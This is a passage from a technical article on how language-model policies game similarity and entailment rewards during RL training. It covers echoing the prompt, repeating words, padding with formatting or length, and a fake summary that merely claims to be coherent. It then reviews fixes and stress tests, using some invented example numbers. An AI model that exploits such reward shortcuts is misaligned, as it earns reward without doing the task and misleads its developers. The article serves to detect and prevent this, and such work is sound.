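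Removing the prompt's words can also delete negations. If the dilemma ended "Do you tell her or not?" and the program matched every word, "repayment on Friday would not undo that" would become "repayment would undo that", the opposite claim. Matching only content words avoids this unless the program also discards function words. Sultan and colleagues identified function words with a standard list from NLTK, which includes "not" and "no".

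Masking also discourages plain references to the people involved. If the reference answer keeps its words, a response can earn similarity by writing "sibling" and "boss" but not the prompt's own words, "brother" and "manager", so a policy could learn to replace the natural words with synonyms. Niu and colleagues note that even a good paraphrase should copy important information, such as names.

The same gap lets through a paraphrased echo such as "Your sibling stole from the store that employs you, and the boss wants a name." It shares no content words with the dilemma, so masking doesn't change it. In the word-averaging example, suppose the echo replaces each of its 12 words with a synonym whose cosine with the original is $s$. The echo then scores $0.77s$ against the unmasked reference, which beats the answer's 0.40 if $s$ is above about 0.52.

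Masking the reference as well removes the words that those synonyms match, but it can leave the reference meaningless. The workplace rule from the first section, "Never take money from the shop. If you know who took it, tell the manager", would become "Never from the. If you know who it, the."

Masking helps even less with an entailment reward that uses the prompt as the premise, because deleting the prompt's words from the response leaves mostly what the response added, which the prompt doesn't entail.

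### Subtracting the prompt's similarity to the target

Instead of changing the text, a developer can correct the score. One seemingly natural correction is to embed the prompt $x$ and subtract its similarity to the target, so that a response earns credit only for getting closer to the target than the prompt already is:

$$R=\cos\big(f(y),f(t)\big)-\cos\big(f(x),f(t)\big)$$

The second term is the same for every response in a GRPO group, so it cancels and the echo keeps its lead.

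The subtraction matters only if a later step treats high and low scores differently. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) rewarded a policy by the average probability it gave to the words of a reference answer after its own reasoning. They subtracted the same probability without the reasoning, then clipped the result to between 0 and 1. Removing this correction lowered accuracy from 55.4% to 52.7% on one benchmark and from 56.5% to 54.1% on another. In group-relative training, the subtraction alone would cancel, so the gain probably came from setting negative results to zero. That step could also have changed which prompts the team discarded, since they filtered out those whose responses earned similar rewards.

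Setting negative results to zero could make things worse for the shop dilemma. If the prompt's cosine with the target is 0.75, the correction acts like the fixed threshold of 0.75 in the first section, which left the reasoned response tied with the off-topic one. If the prompt's cosine is 0.82, as high as the echo's, all four invented responses get zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

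The order of the steps matters for the reward that Zhang and colleagues used for Tibetan. Subtracting a constant $c$ from the score before applying their threshold $\tau$ selects the same responses for reward as raising the threshold to $\tau+c$.

### Subtracting the response's similarity to the prompt

A correction can change the ranking only if it differs between responses. A developer can measure how close each response is to the prompt and subtract that, with a weight $\lambda$:

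$$R=\cos\big(f(y),f(t)\big)-\lambda\cos\big(f(y),f(x)\big)$$

This form goes back to research on paraphrasing, where copying the input is an obvious way to cheat. In *Polly Want a Cracker*, Mao and Lee (2019) submitted unchanged input sentences as paraphrases. On a Twitter dataset, the copies scored 65.26 on BLEU, while the best published system scored 45.74. On image captions, the copies scored only 19.0, while the best system scored 44.0, because different people had described the same picture in different words. Copying scores well when the references share the input's wording, which is also a risk with reference answers to moral dilemmas.

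Sun and Zhou (2012), in *Joint Learning of a Dual SMT System for Paraphrase Generation*, had already proposed a measure called iBLEU to deal with this. For a candidate paraphrase $c$, reference paraphrases $r$ and an input sentence $s$,

$$\text{iBLEU}=\alpha\,\text{BLEU}(c,r)-(1-\alpha)\,\text{BLEU}(c,s).$$

A smaller $\alpha$ penalizes copying more heavily. Sun and Zhou produced paraphrases by translating English into Chinese and back, and tuned the system for iBLEU. Two annotators then rated 100 paraphrases from each setting, giving 200 ratings on each question.

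| α | BLEU with references | BLEU with input | Rated "same meaning" | Rated "almost same" wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30.75 | 53.51 | 114 | 62 |
| 0.9 | 28.28 | 48.08 | 92 | 23 |
| 0.8 | 27.39 | 35.64 | 91 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 23.27 | 26.30 | 60 | 9 |

The penalty reduced copying but removed some of the meaning, and below 0.6 the output became incomprehensible. The system could produce only a limited number of good rewordings. A modern language model can produce many more, so it could probably handle a heavier penalty, but the table shows what to expect when the penalty is too strong.

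Subtraction also doesn't guarantee that a copy scores lower than a system's output. With $\alpha$ = 0.8 and Mao and Lee's Twitter figures, an unchanged copy would score 0.8 × 65.26 − 0.2 × 100 = 32.2. The best system would score 36.6 minus a fifth of its BLEU with the input, so it would score below the copy if that BLEU were above about 22.

Niu and colleagues proposed BERT-iBLEU to prevent this. With $B$ for the BERTScore between the input and the candidate, and $S$ for the BLEU between them, both on a scale from 0 to 1, it is a weighted harmonic mean:

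$$\text{BERT-iBLEU}=\frac{5}{4/B+1/(1-S)}$$

An exact copy has $S=1$ and scores zero, however high $B$ is. A near-copy with $B=0.95$ and $S=0.9$ scores 0.35, while a paraphrase with $B=0.85$ and $S=0.2$ scores 0.84. In Niu and colleagues' comparisons, BERT-iBLEU agreed with people's preferences 68.9% of the time, compared with 39.4% for iBLEU and 45.3% for plain BLEU.

*On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation* (2022) reports instead that the penalty hurt on two other datasets, where BERT-iBLEU correlated less well with human ratings than BERTScore alone did. A penalty for copying may help only when many of the candidates are copies, which would explain both results. *SMCLM* (2025) also evaluates paraphrases with a version of BERT-iBLEU that replaces BERTScore with the cosine between sentence embeddings, which makes the measure more like an embedding reward.

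One of these penalties has been used in training. *Unsupervised Paraphrasing via Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds a weighted reward of $1-\text{BLEU}$ between input and output to its cosine reward, which amounts to subtracting the overlap. This reward applies only if the output is fluent and close enough in meaning, which stops the policy from earning it with random new words. Training raised the reward by up to 54% over the starting model, and people preferred the results to those of other methods. Those comparisons don't isolate the penalty's effect, and unlike advice, a paraphrase doesn't have to add anything to its input.

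With GRPO, an overlap penalty would still affect training after the policy had stopped echoing the prompt. Suppose four sound answers have the same cosine with the target, but 16%, 20%, 24% and 28% of their words come from the prompt. The penalty alone would then determine their advantages, however small $\lambda$ is, just as the keyword count could in An and Du's reward. The policy would learn to avoid the prompt's words even where they are the natural ones. This is a derivation that no training run has tested.

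A penalty that starts only above a set amount of overlap would not affect any of the four answers. *Output-Space Search* (2026) uses a strict version for code, giving zero reward to any output that nearly duplicates an example the policy was given for guidance. Another option is to penalise long copied runs more than single words. *Paraphrase Generation as Zero-Shot Multilingual Translation* (2020) does something similar while generating text, with a penalty that can grow with the length of the run, up to four words. An answer could then mention the brother and the manager and lose little reward.

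### Projecting out the prompt

*Projection* removes the prompt's direction from the embeddings before comparing them. If $x$, $y$ and $t$ now stand for the embeddings of the prompt, response and target, all of length 1, the projected response and target are

$$y'=y-(y\cdot x)\,x,\qquad t'=t-(t\cdot x)\,x.$$

In an invented three-dimensional example, the prompt's embedding is $x=(1,0,0)$ and the target's is $t=(0.6,0.8,0)$. An echo of the prompt at $(0.95,0.31,0)$ lies close to the prompt, and an answer at $(0.3,0.6,0.74)$ lies farther away. A second answer, at $(0.6,0.6,0.53)$, has as much of the target's non-prompt content as the first but is closer to the prompt, perhaps because it names the people involved.

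| Response | Original cosine | Minus similarity to prompt (λ = 1) | Dot product after projection | Cosine after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | 0.82 | −0.13 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Answer | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Answer that names the people | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.75 |

The dot product after projection gives both answers the same score, which is higher than the echo's. Full subtraction also ranks the echo last, but it penalises the second answer for staying close to the prompt.

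The last column shows how a small programming choice can reverse the result. Projection reduces the echo to $(0,0.31,0)$ and the target to $(0,0.8,0)$. These vectors point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1, and the echo's lead over the first answer grows from 0.16 to 0.37. An ordinary cosine function gives this result for projected embeddings because it rescales both vectors to length 1. Rescaling only the target would be harmless, since it multiplies every response's score by the same amount.

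Multiplying out the dot product shows how projection relates to subtraction:

$$y'\cdot t'=y\cdot t-(t\cdot x)(y\cdot x)$$

Projection is therefore equivalent to subtraction with $\lambda$ set to the prompt's similarity to the target, here 0.6. The penalty is strong when the target resembles the prompt and disappears when the two are unrelated. In this example, any $\lambda$ above about 0.24 would put the first answer ahead of the echo. Above 0.6, the highest-scoring direction would point partly away from the prompt, so the reward would start to favour responses that avoid the subject.

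Embedding-based subtraction and projection can catch paraphrases of the prompt that masking misses, because a good embedding model places a paraphrase close to the original. But the prompt's direction represents the dilemma's subject as well as its wording, so removing it also removes some of the evidence that a response is relevant. If the target text is the prompt itself, projection removes the whole target, and every response scores zero.

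## Training the scorer to ignore overlap, or replacing it

Masking and subtraction change the scorer's input or output but not the scorer itself. A developer can instead retrain the scorer so that shared words influence it less, which researchers call *debiasing*, or replace it with a model trained on ratings of whole responses.

Most of the debiasing experiments below date from 2019 to 2023 and used classifiers about the size of BERT, which are still attractive as rewards because they take little compute to run.

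### Adding counterexamples

The simplest method changes only the training data. McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 sentence pairs from the same 30 templates as HANS, their test of overlap errors, and added them to MNLI's 393,000. BERT trained on the combined data got every HANS category right, and its MNLI accuracy barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%.

A perfect score could mean that BERT had memorised the templates. To check, the team trained it five more times, each time leaving out six templates and then testing it on those six. The table shows some of the results.

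| Premise | Hypothesis from a template left out of training | Correct label | Accuracy with MNLI only | With the other templates added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist | The artist mentioned the senators | Not entailed | 0% | 100% |
| The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker | The lawyer saw the banker | Not entailed | 22% | 98% |
| The managers heard the secretary resigned | The managers heard the secretary | Not entailed | 2% | 10% |
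| The senators were helped by the managers | The senators helped the managers | Not entailed | 0% | 0% |
| The authors were supported by the tourists | The tourists supported the authors | Entailed | 100% | 0% |

Across all 30 templates, accuracy on the non-entailed examples rose from 12% to 56%, while accuracy on the entailed ones fell from 97% to 73%. Part of the improvement therefore came from rejecting more hypotheses, whether or not they were entailed. The last two rows show that when the added data contained only one kind of passive sentence, BERT gave the other kind the same label.

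The team also tried an outside dataset of sentences that compare two things. Accuracy on its non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Counterexamples evidently work best against errors that resemble them. A policy trained against the scorer could still find errors that the counterexamples don't cover.

### Product of experts

In 2019, two teams independently proposed a method that needs no new examples: Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. The developer first trains a weak model that sees only features of the suspected shortcut, such as the share of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise. The main model sees the full text. If $b(c\mid x)$ and $p(c\mid x)$ are the probabilities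 that the weak and main models give to label $c$, training combines them into

$$\hat p(c\mid x)=\frac{b(c\mid x)\,p(c\mid x)}{\sum_k b(k\mid x)\,p(k\mid x)}.$$

The loss is $-\log\hat p$ for the correct label, and it updates only the main model. After training, the developer discards the weak model and scores responses with $p$ alone.

MNLI's counts show why this works. Among the training examples whose hypothesis words all occur in the premise, 2,158 support the overlap heuristic and 261 contradict it. Suppose there are only two labels, "entailed" and "not entailed", and the main model starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. Each example pushes the model towards its label with a strength of one minus the probability the model gives that label. In ordinary training, the pushes initially total 1,079 towards entailment and about 131 against it.

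A weak model that uses only overlap would learn to give entailment a probability of 2,158/2,419, or 0.89. When its predictions are combined with the main model's, each supporting example influences the main model with a weight of 0.11 and each contradicting example with a weight of 0.89. The weights for each group add up to 233, so overlap alone no longer pushes the main model toward either label.

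He et al. tested this with BERT. The table gives F1 scores for the non-entailed half of HANS. F1 combines the share of the model's rejections that were correct with the share of non-entailed hypotheses that it rejected.

| Training method | MNLI accuracy | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| Product, weak model sees overlap, negation and length | 81.7 | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |
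| Product, weak model sees only the hypothesis | 84.3 | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| Deleting examples that the overlap model gets right | 51.7 | 66.0 | 66.3 | 67.3 |

The last row looks good on HANS only because the model rejected almost everything, which gives an F1 of 66.7 on a balanced test. In the third row, the largest gain on lexical overlap came from using a weak model that never saw the premise and so couldn't have measured overlap. Some of the improvement must have come from something other than removing the overlap shortcut.

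Debiasing also reduced accuracy on ordinary examples, especially for weaker models. Debiasing with the overlap features lowered a small attention model's accuracy on MNLI from 72.2% to 58.8%. This matters to a developer who wants a small scorer to keep running costs low.

A product of experts can also overcorrect. Clark and colleagues added a marker to MNLI that usually revealed the label, plus a second marker that showed when the first was random. The main model learned to detect when the weak model would be wrong and to cancel its influence. In those cases, the main model gave the label suggested by the marker an average probability of 22.5%, compared with 33% if it had ignored the marker. An overcorrected entailment scorer might likewise penalise words from the prompt even where a good answer needs them.

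Their remedy, the *learned mixin*, replaces $b$ with $b^{g(x)}$, where $g(x)$ is a non-negative weight, learned by the main model, that sets how much the weak model counts on each example. The average probability was then 34.5%, almost exactly neutral. But the main model can also set $g(x)$ to zero and learn the shortcut itself. An added penalty discourages this, although the team had to tune its strength on the test set.

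### Lowering the classifier's confidence

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, tried to reduce reliance on overlap without losing ordinary accuracy. Their method, *confidence regularisation*, starts with a *teacher*, a classifier with ordinary training, which gives label $j$ a probability of $\hat p_j$. An overlap-only model gives the correct label a probability of $b$. The new classifier learns to reproduce softened versions of the teacher's probabilities:

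$$S_j=\frac{\hat p_j^{\,1-b}}{\sum_k \hat p_k^{\,1-b}}$$

Suppose the teacher gives the three labels probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. If the example is easy for the overlap-only model ($b=0.9$), the targets become 0.42, 0.30 and 0.28. If it is hard ($b=0.2$), the top probability only falls to 0.90. The classifier still learns from every example, but the easy ones no longer train it to be highly confident.

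Confidence regularisation raised average accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1%, while MNLI accuracy stayed at 84.3%. A product of experts reached 69.2% on HANS in the same comparison, so the advantage of confidence regularisation was that it preserved MNLI accuracy.

Using such a classifier as a reward might also reduce copying in summaries. If it reproduced these targets on new text, a copied sentence would receive a log probability of −0.87 and a faithful paraphrase with little overlap would receive −0.10. But a reasoned response to the shop dilemma, with an entailment probability of perhaps 0.05, would receive −3.0 and still score below the copy. No one has trained a policy to test this prediction.

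### Faithfulness metrics that tracked copying

HANS sentences are artificial, so overlap might not mislead scorers on real text. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, tested two entailment-based metrics of whether a summary is faithful to its article. FactCC judges the whole summary, and DAE judges the grammatical links between its words. They used human ratings of summaries that 16 systems wrote for CNN and Daily Mail news articles.

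Both metrics correlated more strongly with density, the measure that gives extra weight to long copied runs, than with the human ratings.

| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with density |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

Density by itself predicted the human ratings about as well as DAE did and significantly better than FactCC. Two metrics that check whether a chatbot's reply follows from a Wikipedia passage showed the same pattern. They had correlations of 0.30 and 0.37 with human judgements, but both had a correlation of about 0.51 with density. The second metric was trained on deliberately misleading examples, but this didn't remove its link with density.

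These correlations don't prove that the metrics relied on copying, because copied summaries are usually faithful and an accurate metric would also correlate with density. A better test is to compare systems that all copy relatively little. Durmus and colleagues selected systems with a faithfulness rating above 4.5 out of 5 and a density below 30, then measured how often each metric ranked a pair of them in the same order as people did.

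| Metric | All pairs of systems | Pairs of faithful systems that copy less |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.5% | 26.6% |
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC retrained with a newer encoder | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| The same, with gradient reversal | 85.3% | 59.2% |

On the harder comparison, FactCC and DAE did worse than chance, but a developer who looked only at the first column would have thought that both metrics worked. The systems in the harder comparison differed little in faithfulness and were only some of the original 16, so the percentages rest on few pairs. The limit on density was also loose enough that the echo of the shop dilemma, with a density of 8.08, would have been well under it.

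The last row shows the team's remedy, **gradient reversal**. A second small network tries to predict density from the classifier's internal representation of the text. If $L_f$ is the loss on faithfulness and $L_d$ the loss on predicting density, the second network tries to reduce $L_d$, while the shared encoder tries to reduce

$$L_f-\lambda L_d.$$

The encoder learns a representation that helps predict faithfulness but not density. The weight $\lambda$ rises gradually from 0 to 1. The developer has to identify density as the shortcut, but a program can compute density for every training example.

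The classifier in the row above is identical except that it lacks the density network, so the new encoder can't explain the gain. The correlation with density also fell, to 0.28. Still, 59.2% is only nine points above chance, and the team tested the metric on finished summaries, not as a reward.

### What a debiased classifier can still get wrong

A classifier can still encode word overlap internally after its answers improve. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) used small *probes*, classifiers that try to recover a property from another model's internal representation. Every debiasing method in the study improved results on non-entailed HANS examples but also made overlap easier to recover than it was after ordinary training. The method with the largest improvement made overlap easiest to recover.

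Information about overlap that remains in the classifier may not be a defect, since the classifier might have to detect overlap to correct for it. A frozen scorer could work well with that information still there. But fine-tuning the classifier on new data, or using its internal vectors as sentence embeddings, could bring the shortcut back.

HANS also tests only pairs with high overlap. *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) grouped sentence pairs by overlap. BERT recognised 99.7% of entailed pairs when all the hypothesis's words occurred in the premise, but only 64.5% when 20% to 40% did. RoBERTa fell from 99.7% to 78.5%. A scorer with these errors would give a faithful paraphrase a lower reward than a copy, even if it had learned to reject every false hypothesis in HANS.

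The methods so far all require someone to identify the shortcut in advance, and a classifier can rely on several. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) built separate weak models for word overlap, clues in the hypothesis and sentence length. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) instead trained its auxiliary models without labels marking the biased examples. On non-entailed HANS examples, the resulting classifier scored 83.7% for lexical overlap but only 26.4% for subsequences and 45.2% for constituents.

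Reducing a classifier's other biases doesn't guarantee that it will ignore overlap either. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) reports low HANS accuracy for its classifier. The paper suggests that HANS was too different from the training data, because the training sentences often had 20 or 30 tokens and shared only one or two with their partners, while HANS pairs share nearly all of theirs. Responses that repeat the prompt would be just as different from that training data.

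### Hard negatives for embedding models

An embedding model has no entailment label to correct, but a developer can add hard negatives to its contrastive training. For moral advice, each training example could pair a reference answer with a good answer in different words, and use a response that repeats the dilemma's wording as the hard negative.

With the contrastive loss given earlier and $\tau=0.05$, training does little to widen the gap once the partner's cosine exceeds the echo's by about 0.2, because the loss on that comparison is then only 0.018. In the invented example from the first section, the echo's cosine was 0.08 higher than the reasoned response's, so a shift of about 0.2 would reverse the ranking.

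But the negatives could teach a new shortcut. If every negative repeats the prompt's words and every good answer avoids them, the model can succeed by penalising those words. To prevent this, the training data would also need good answers that mention the brother and the manager, and negatives that restate the prompt with synonyms for those words. This follows from the loss function, and it would take an experiment to show how well an embedding model generalised from such examples.

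### Learning from rated responses

Debiasing corrects a classifier's errors, but it doesn't help when copying is a correct answer under the reward. In that case, the developer needs a scorer that measures something else, such as overall quality.

PrefBERT, which *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* introduced in June 2025, is a small scorer of this kind. It has 150 million parameters and learned from about 19,000 examples, each with a reference answer, a generated answer and a quality rating $s$ from 1 to 5. PrefBERT reads both answers together and outputs a score $\hat r$ between 0 and 1. Its training minimises the average of

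$$\left(\hat r-\frac{s-1}{4}\right)^2.$$

An embedding model rewards an answer that echoes the prompt for every feature the answer shares with the reference. PrefBERT could still learn to give such an answer a low score if the rated answers it trains on included similar ones with low ratings. But its input doesn't include the prompt, so it can't detect whether an answer's words came from there.

The team trained policies with GRPO on three collections of open-ended questions and instructions, using a different reward for each policy. ROUGE-L and BERTScore reward similarity to the reference. The general reward model has about three billion parameters and was trained on people's preferences between responses. The table shows results for the three-billion-parameter policies, with both ratings out of 5.

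| Reward | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Repeated word pairs | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 4.7% | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 8.6% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 4.6% | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 4.3% | 258 |
| General reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 4.2% | 710 |

The BERTScore reward rose by about 0.25 during training, but people rated the resulting answers almost the same as the starting model's. For a smaller policy with 1.5 billion parameters, GPT-4 rated 38.9% of the answers at least 4 out of 5 before training, 6.5% after training with BERTScore as the reward, and 65.4% after training with PrefBERT.

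The similarity-trained policies also tended to give generic answers. When a prompt asked them to sort a list of AI technologies into categories, they defined each technology instead. Such an answer resembles a prompt echo because it names everything in the prompt without doing the task. It isn't direct evidence of copying, since the team measured repetition within answers, not overlap with the prompt.

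PrefBERT's advantage over the starting model was smaller when people rated the answers than when GPT-4 did. The human raters were four of the paper's authors, who didn't know which model had written each answer. The share of answers with structured formatting rose from 29% to 81%. The raters found these answers easier to read, but PrefBERT may have learned to reward formatting for its own sake.

The general reward model shows that learning from human preferences isn't enough by itself. By step 60, the policy trained with it was writing the maximum of 1,024 tokens per answer. GPT-4 rated those answers higher on average than any other trained policy's, but people rated them well below the starting model's.

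### Language models as judges with a rubric

A developer can give a language-model judge both the prompt and the response, and instruct it to give no credit for restating the question. Developers usually give the judge a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good response, and ask for one overall score. The judge can detect restatement without an overlap-only model, but a policy can still learn to exploit flaws that the judge misses.

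*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in a four-billion-parameter model that wrote short stories. With a fixed rubric, the training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its starting version did not improve consistently. Its score for repeated word sequences rose from 11.5 to 13.6, and some stories contained stray non-English tokens. The model repeated words within its stories rather than echoing the prompt, but this is another way to get reward by reusing words.

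In the team's alternative, the judge compared responses in pairs, one criterion at a time, and each response's reward was its share of wins. The team also added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave it half the total weight, with the older criteria sharing the rest. Repetition fell to 7.5, well below the starting model's level. In 70.5% of comparisons, people preferred the resulting stories to the starting model's.

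Training moved to another criterion every 100 steps because of earlier results from runs that used one criterion throughout. In those runs, stories kept improving on that criterion for 200 steps, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Similarly, training with a reward that measured only fairness might keep making moral advice fairer after its overall quality had started to decline.

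The wording of a rubric can also encourage a model to echo the prompt. The first criterion in the story rubric is whether the story includes all the key elements and details of the prompt. This is reasonable for a story, but the easiest way to meet a similar criterion for moral advice would be to restate the dilemma, and a judge that applied the criterion perfectly would reward that.

The closest test to moral advice used HealthBench, a set of health conversations. The rubric curriculum improved the starting model's score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric. The curriculum still improved the score by 13.4% when absolute scores replaced the paired comparisons. Motwani and colleagues attribute this to criteria that are easier to check, such as whether a response lists a treatment's side effects. It is similarly easy to check whether advice states a decision, but harder to check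 whether its reasons support that decision.

### Cost and behaviour during training

Replacing the scorer usually takes more computation than debiasing it. In the story experiments, the policy generated eight responses per prompt, which makes 28 pairs. When all 13 criteria are active, comparing each pair once on each criterion takes 364 judgements per prompt.

| Scorer | What the developer must supply | Model calls to score eight responses | What happened to trained policies |
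|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased entailment classifier | Usually a known shortcut | 8 small | Tested only on fixed texts |
| PrefBERT | Rated answers and a reference for each prompt | 8 small | Higher ratings, much more formatting |
| Judge with a fixed rubric | Written criteria | 8 large | More repetition, little lasting gain |
| Judge with paired comparisons and a curriculum | Criteria and an order for them | Up to 364 large | Less repetition, gains past 1,000 steps |

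PrefBERT and rubric judges can penalise a shortcut that nobody has identified, if its effects happen to lower the ratings or fail the criteria. They can also introduce their own shortcuts, so it matters how often they misjudge the responses the policy writes.

Motwani and colleagues derive a formula for this. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in quality between two responses and $q$ the probability that the judge prefers the better one. When the reward is a response's expected share of wins and the KL penalty $\beta$ is strong, one idealised update changes average quality by about

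$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb E\Big[|\Delta|\big(q-\tfrac12\big)\Big].$$

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1. The judge ranks a reasoned response above an echo only 30% of the time, although the reasoned response is better by 0.8. In every other pair, the difference is 0.1 and the judge is right 90% of the time. Training then lowers average quality when echoes make up between about 11% and 89% of responses. At 11%, the judge still ranks 78% of all pairs correctly.

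## Testing a reward and watching a training run

A developer can check whether a scorer favours echoes before training anything, because the check needs only the scorer and some texts. The test described here uses seven responses to each prompt. For the shop dilemma, with a reference answer that recommends telling the manager, they could be these:

| Response | Text |
|---|---|
| Good answer | Tell your manager that your brother took the cash. Until she knows, everyone else who works in the shop is under suspicion. |
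| Good answer in fresh words | Report him. While the thief stays unnamed, innocent staff carry the blame. |
| Verbatim echo | Your brother took cash from the shop where you both work. Your manager has asked you who took the money. |
| Shuffled echo | The same 20 words in random order |
| Echo with the verdict reversed | The echo, then "You should not tell her." |
| Moral boilerplate | We should be fair and honest and treat others with respect. |
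| Boilerplate with the wrong decision | The boilerplate, then "So say nothing." |

"Wrong" here means contrary to the reference answer, so the prompts should be dilemmas on which people largely agree.

The two good answers make the same argument, so a fair scorer would score each higher about half the time. If the one that names the brother and the manager nearly always scores higher, the scorer is rewarding the prompt's vocabulary. Shuffling removes the echo's meaning but keeps its words, so a shuffled echo that still scores well suggests word matching. The reversed verdict tests whether the score depends on what a response recommends.

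The test should report how often each kind of bad response beats or ties the good answer to the same prompt. Ties count because GRPO gives both responses the same advantage when their rewards are equal. This table shows invented numbers for a test with 200 dilemmas.

| Bad response | Beats or ties the good answer | Beats or ties the answer in fresh words |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim echo | 31% | 64% |
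| Shuffled echo | 24% | 55% |
| Echo with the verdict reversed | 38% | 71% |
| Moral boilerplate | 6% | 18% |
| Boilerplate with the wrong decision | 9% | 22% |

A scorer with these results would be unsafe to train against. The echo keeps most of its wins after shuffling, so most of its success comes from vocabulary. Adding the wrong verdict helps it, presumably because "tell her" matches the reference despite the "not". With 200 dilemmas, the 31% has a margin of error of about six points, which is small enough to detect a serious fault but too large to choose between two similar scorers.

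### Published stress tests

Researchers have used similar controls on metrics that grade machine-written text. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) includes templates that jumble a text's words or add irrelevant material, to see whether the score falls. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), He, Zhang and colleagues count a metric as failing if damaged texts do not score worse on average than good ones. In one test, which is close to the verbatim echo, they submitted whole news articles as summaries of themselves and compared the scores with those of human-written summaries.

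| Metric | Human summary | Copied article |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore recall | 0.266 | 0.332 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.181 | −0.177 |
| BERTScore, both combined | 0.223 | 0.065 |
| UniEval overall | 0.864 | 0.920 |

The copied article gets high recall because it contains nearly everything a summary could mention, while precision penalises the extra text. An echo of a short dilemma has little extra text, so precision would be less effective against copying in that case. UniEval is a trained model that scores coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. He, Zhang and colleagues point out that a copied article is not strictly worse on any of these, so UniEval's high score reflects a missing criterion, as a high score from a perfect entailment classifier would.

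They also tried a text that contained no summary, only the claim that it was a coherent, consistent and relevant one. UniEval gave it 0.905, again higher than its score for the human summaries.

Published results also support the shuffled and reversed controls. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) reports that BLEURT, a learned metric, responded to dropped and repeated words but not to swapped ones. Language-model judges can also miss reversals. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criterion for grading health answers and left the answers unchanged. The judge should have reversed its verdict, but it kept the original one in 83.2% of cases for one model's answers and 67.8% for another's.

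The fresh-words control matters when a developer is choosing between scorers. *reWordBench* (2025) found that reward models became less accurate when their test items were paraphrased, and that the models' ranking changed. The layout of the test items can matter even more. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), five reward models scored between 0.417 and 0.585 on a set of moral items under one template and between 0.693 and 0.787 under another. The developer should therefore give the scorer the seven responses in exactly the format that training will use.

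Existing software can do parts of this work. *RubricRobustness* (Sharma, Kenstler and Liu) damages answers that a judge has already scored by flipping statements, removing parts and adding off-topic text. The *Judge Reliability Harness* also generates edits that preserve meaning, which should leave the score unchanged.

### Why a good correlation can hide the fault

Developers more often validate a scorer by correlating its scores with human ratings. Suppose the correlation is 0.80 on ordinary responses, and 2% of the test responses are echoes. People rate the echoes 1.5 standard deviations below the average ordinary response, but the scorer places them two standard deviations above it, higher than roughly 98% of ordinary responses. The overall correlation still falls only to about 0.70, which many developers would accept.

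Pooling responses from different prompts can also mislead, because some of the correlation may come from the scorer giving higher scores to all responses to certain prompts, and GRPO cancels such differences. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) makes this point about a reward model that scored identical responses higher when the prompt described a white or male person. The part of that preference that was the same for every response to a prompt had no effect on GRPO, but a separate preference for responses tailored to the prompt did affect it.

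Pooled and within-prompt results can favour different scorers. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained two versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model that differed only in whether the training loss used each prompt's average rating. The version without the averages was slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt (76.1% of pairs compared with 75.3%), but the top 30% of responses it selected across all prompts had lower human ratings than the other version's selection. The within-prompt figure is the relevant one for GRPO.

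A test can also use only pairs in which the shortcut favors the worse response. *BiasReducer* (2026) does this for style, keeping only pairs in which the response people rejected was at least 1.3 times as long as the one they preferred and had at least as much formatting. A test for overlap would keep only pairs in which people preferred the response with fewer of the prompt's words.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports this kind of split for three reward models trained on human preferences.

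| Reward model | Preferred response has more overlap | Preferred response has less overlap |
|---|---|---|
| GRM (2 billion parameters) | 92.2% | 89.9% |
| FsfairX (7 billion) | 79.5% | 82.5% |
| INF (70 billion) | 97.4% | 95.7% |

The differences are small and don't all point the same way. FsfairX had a much larger problem with length, scoring 95.1% when people preferred the longer response and 77.9% when they preferred the shorter one. The small differences are mildly reassuring about preference-trained reward models, but the test pairs were ordinary responses rather than echoes of the prompt, and the models were not embedding or entailment scorers.

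### What to track during training

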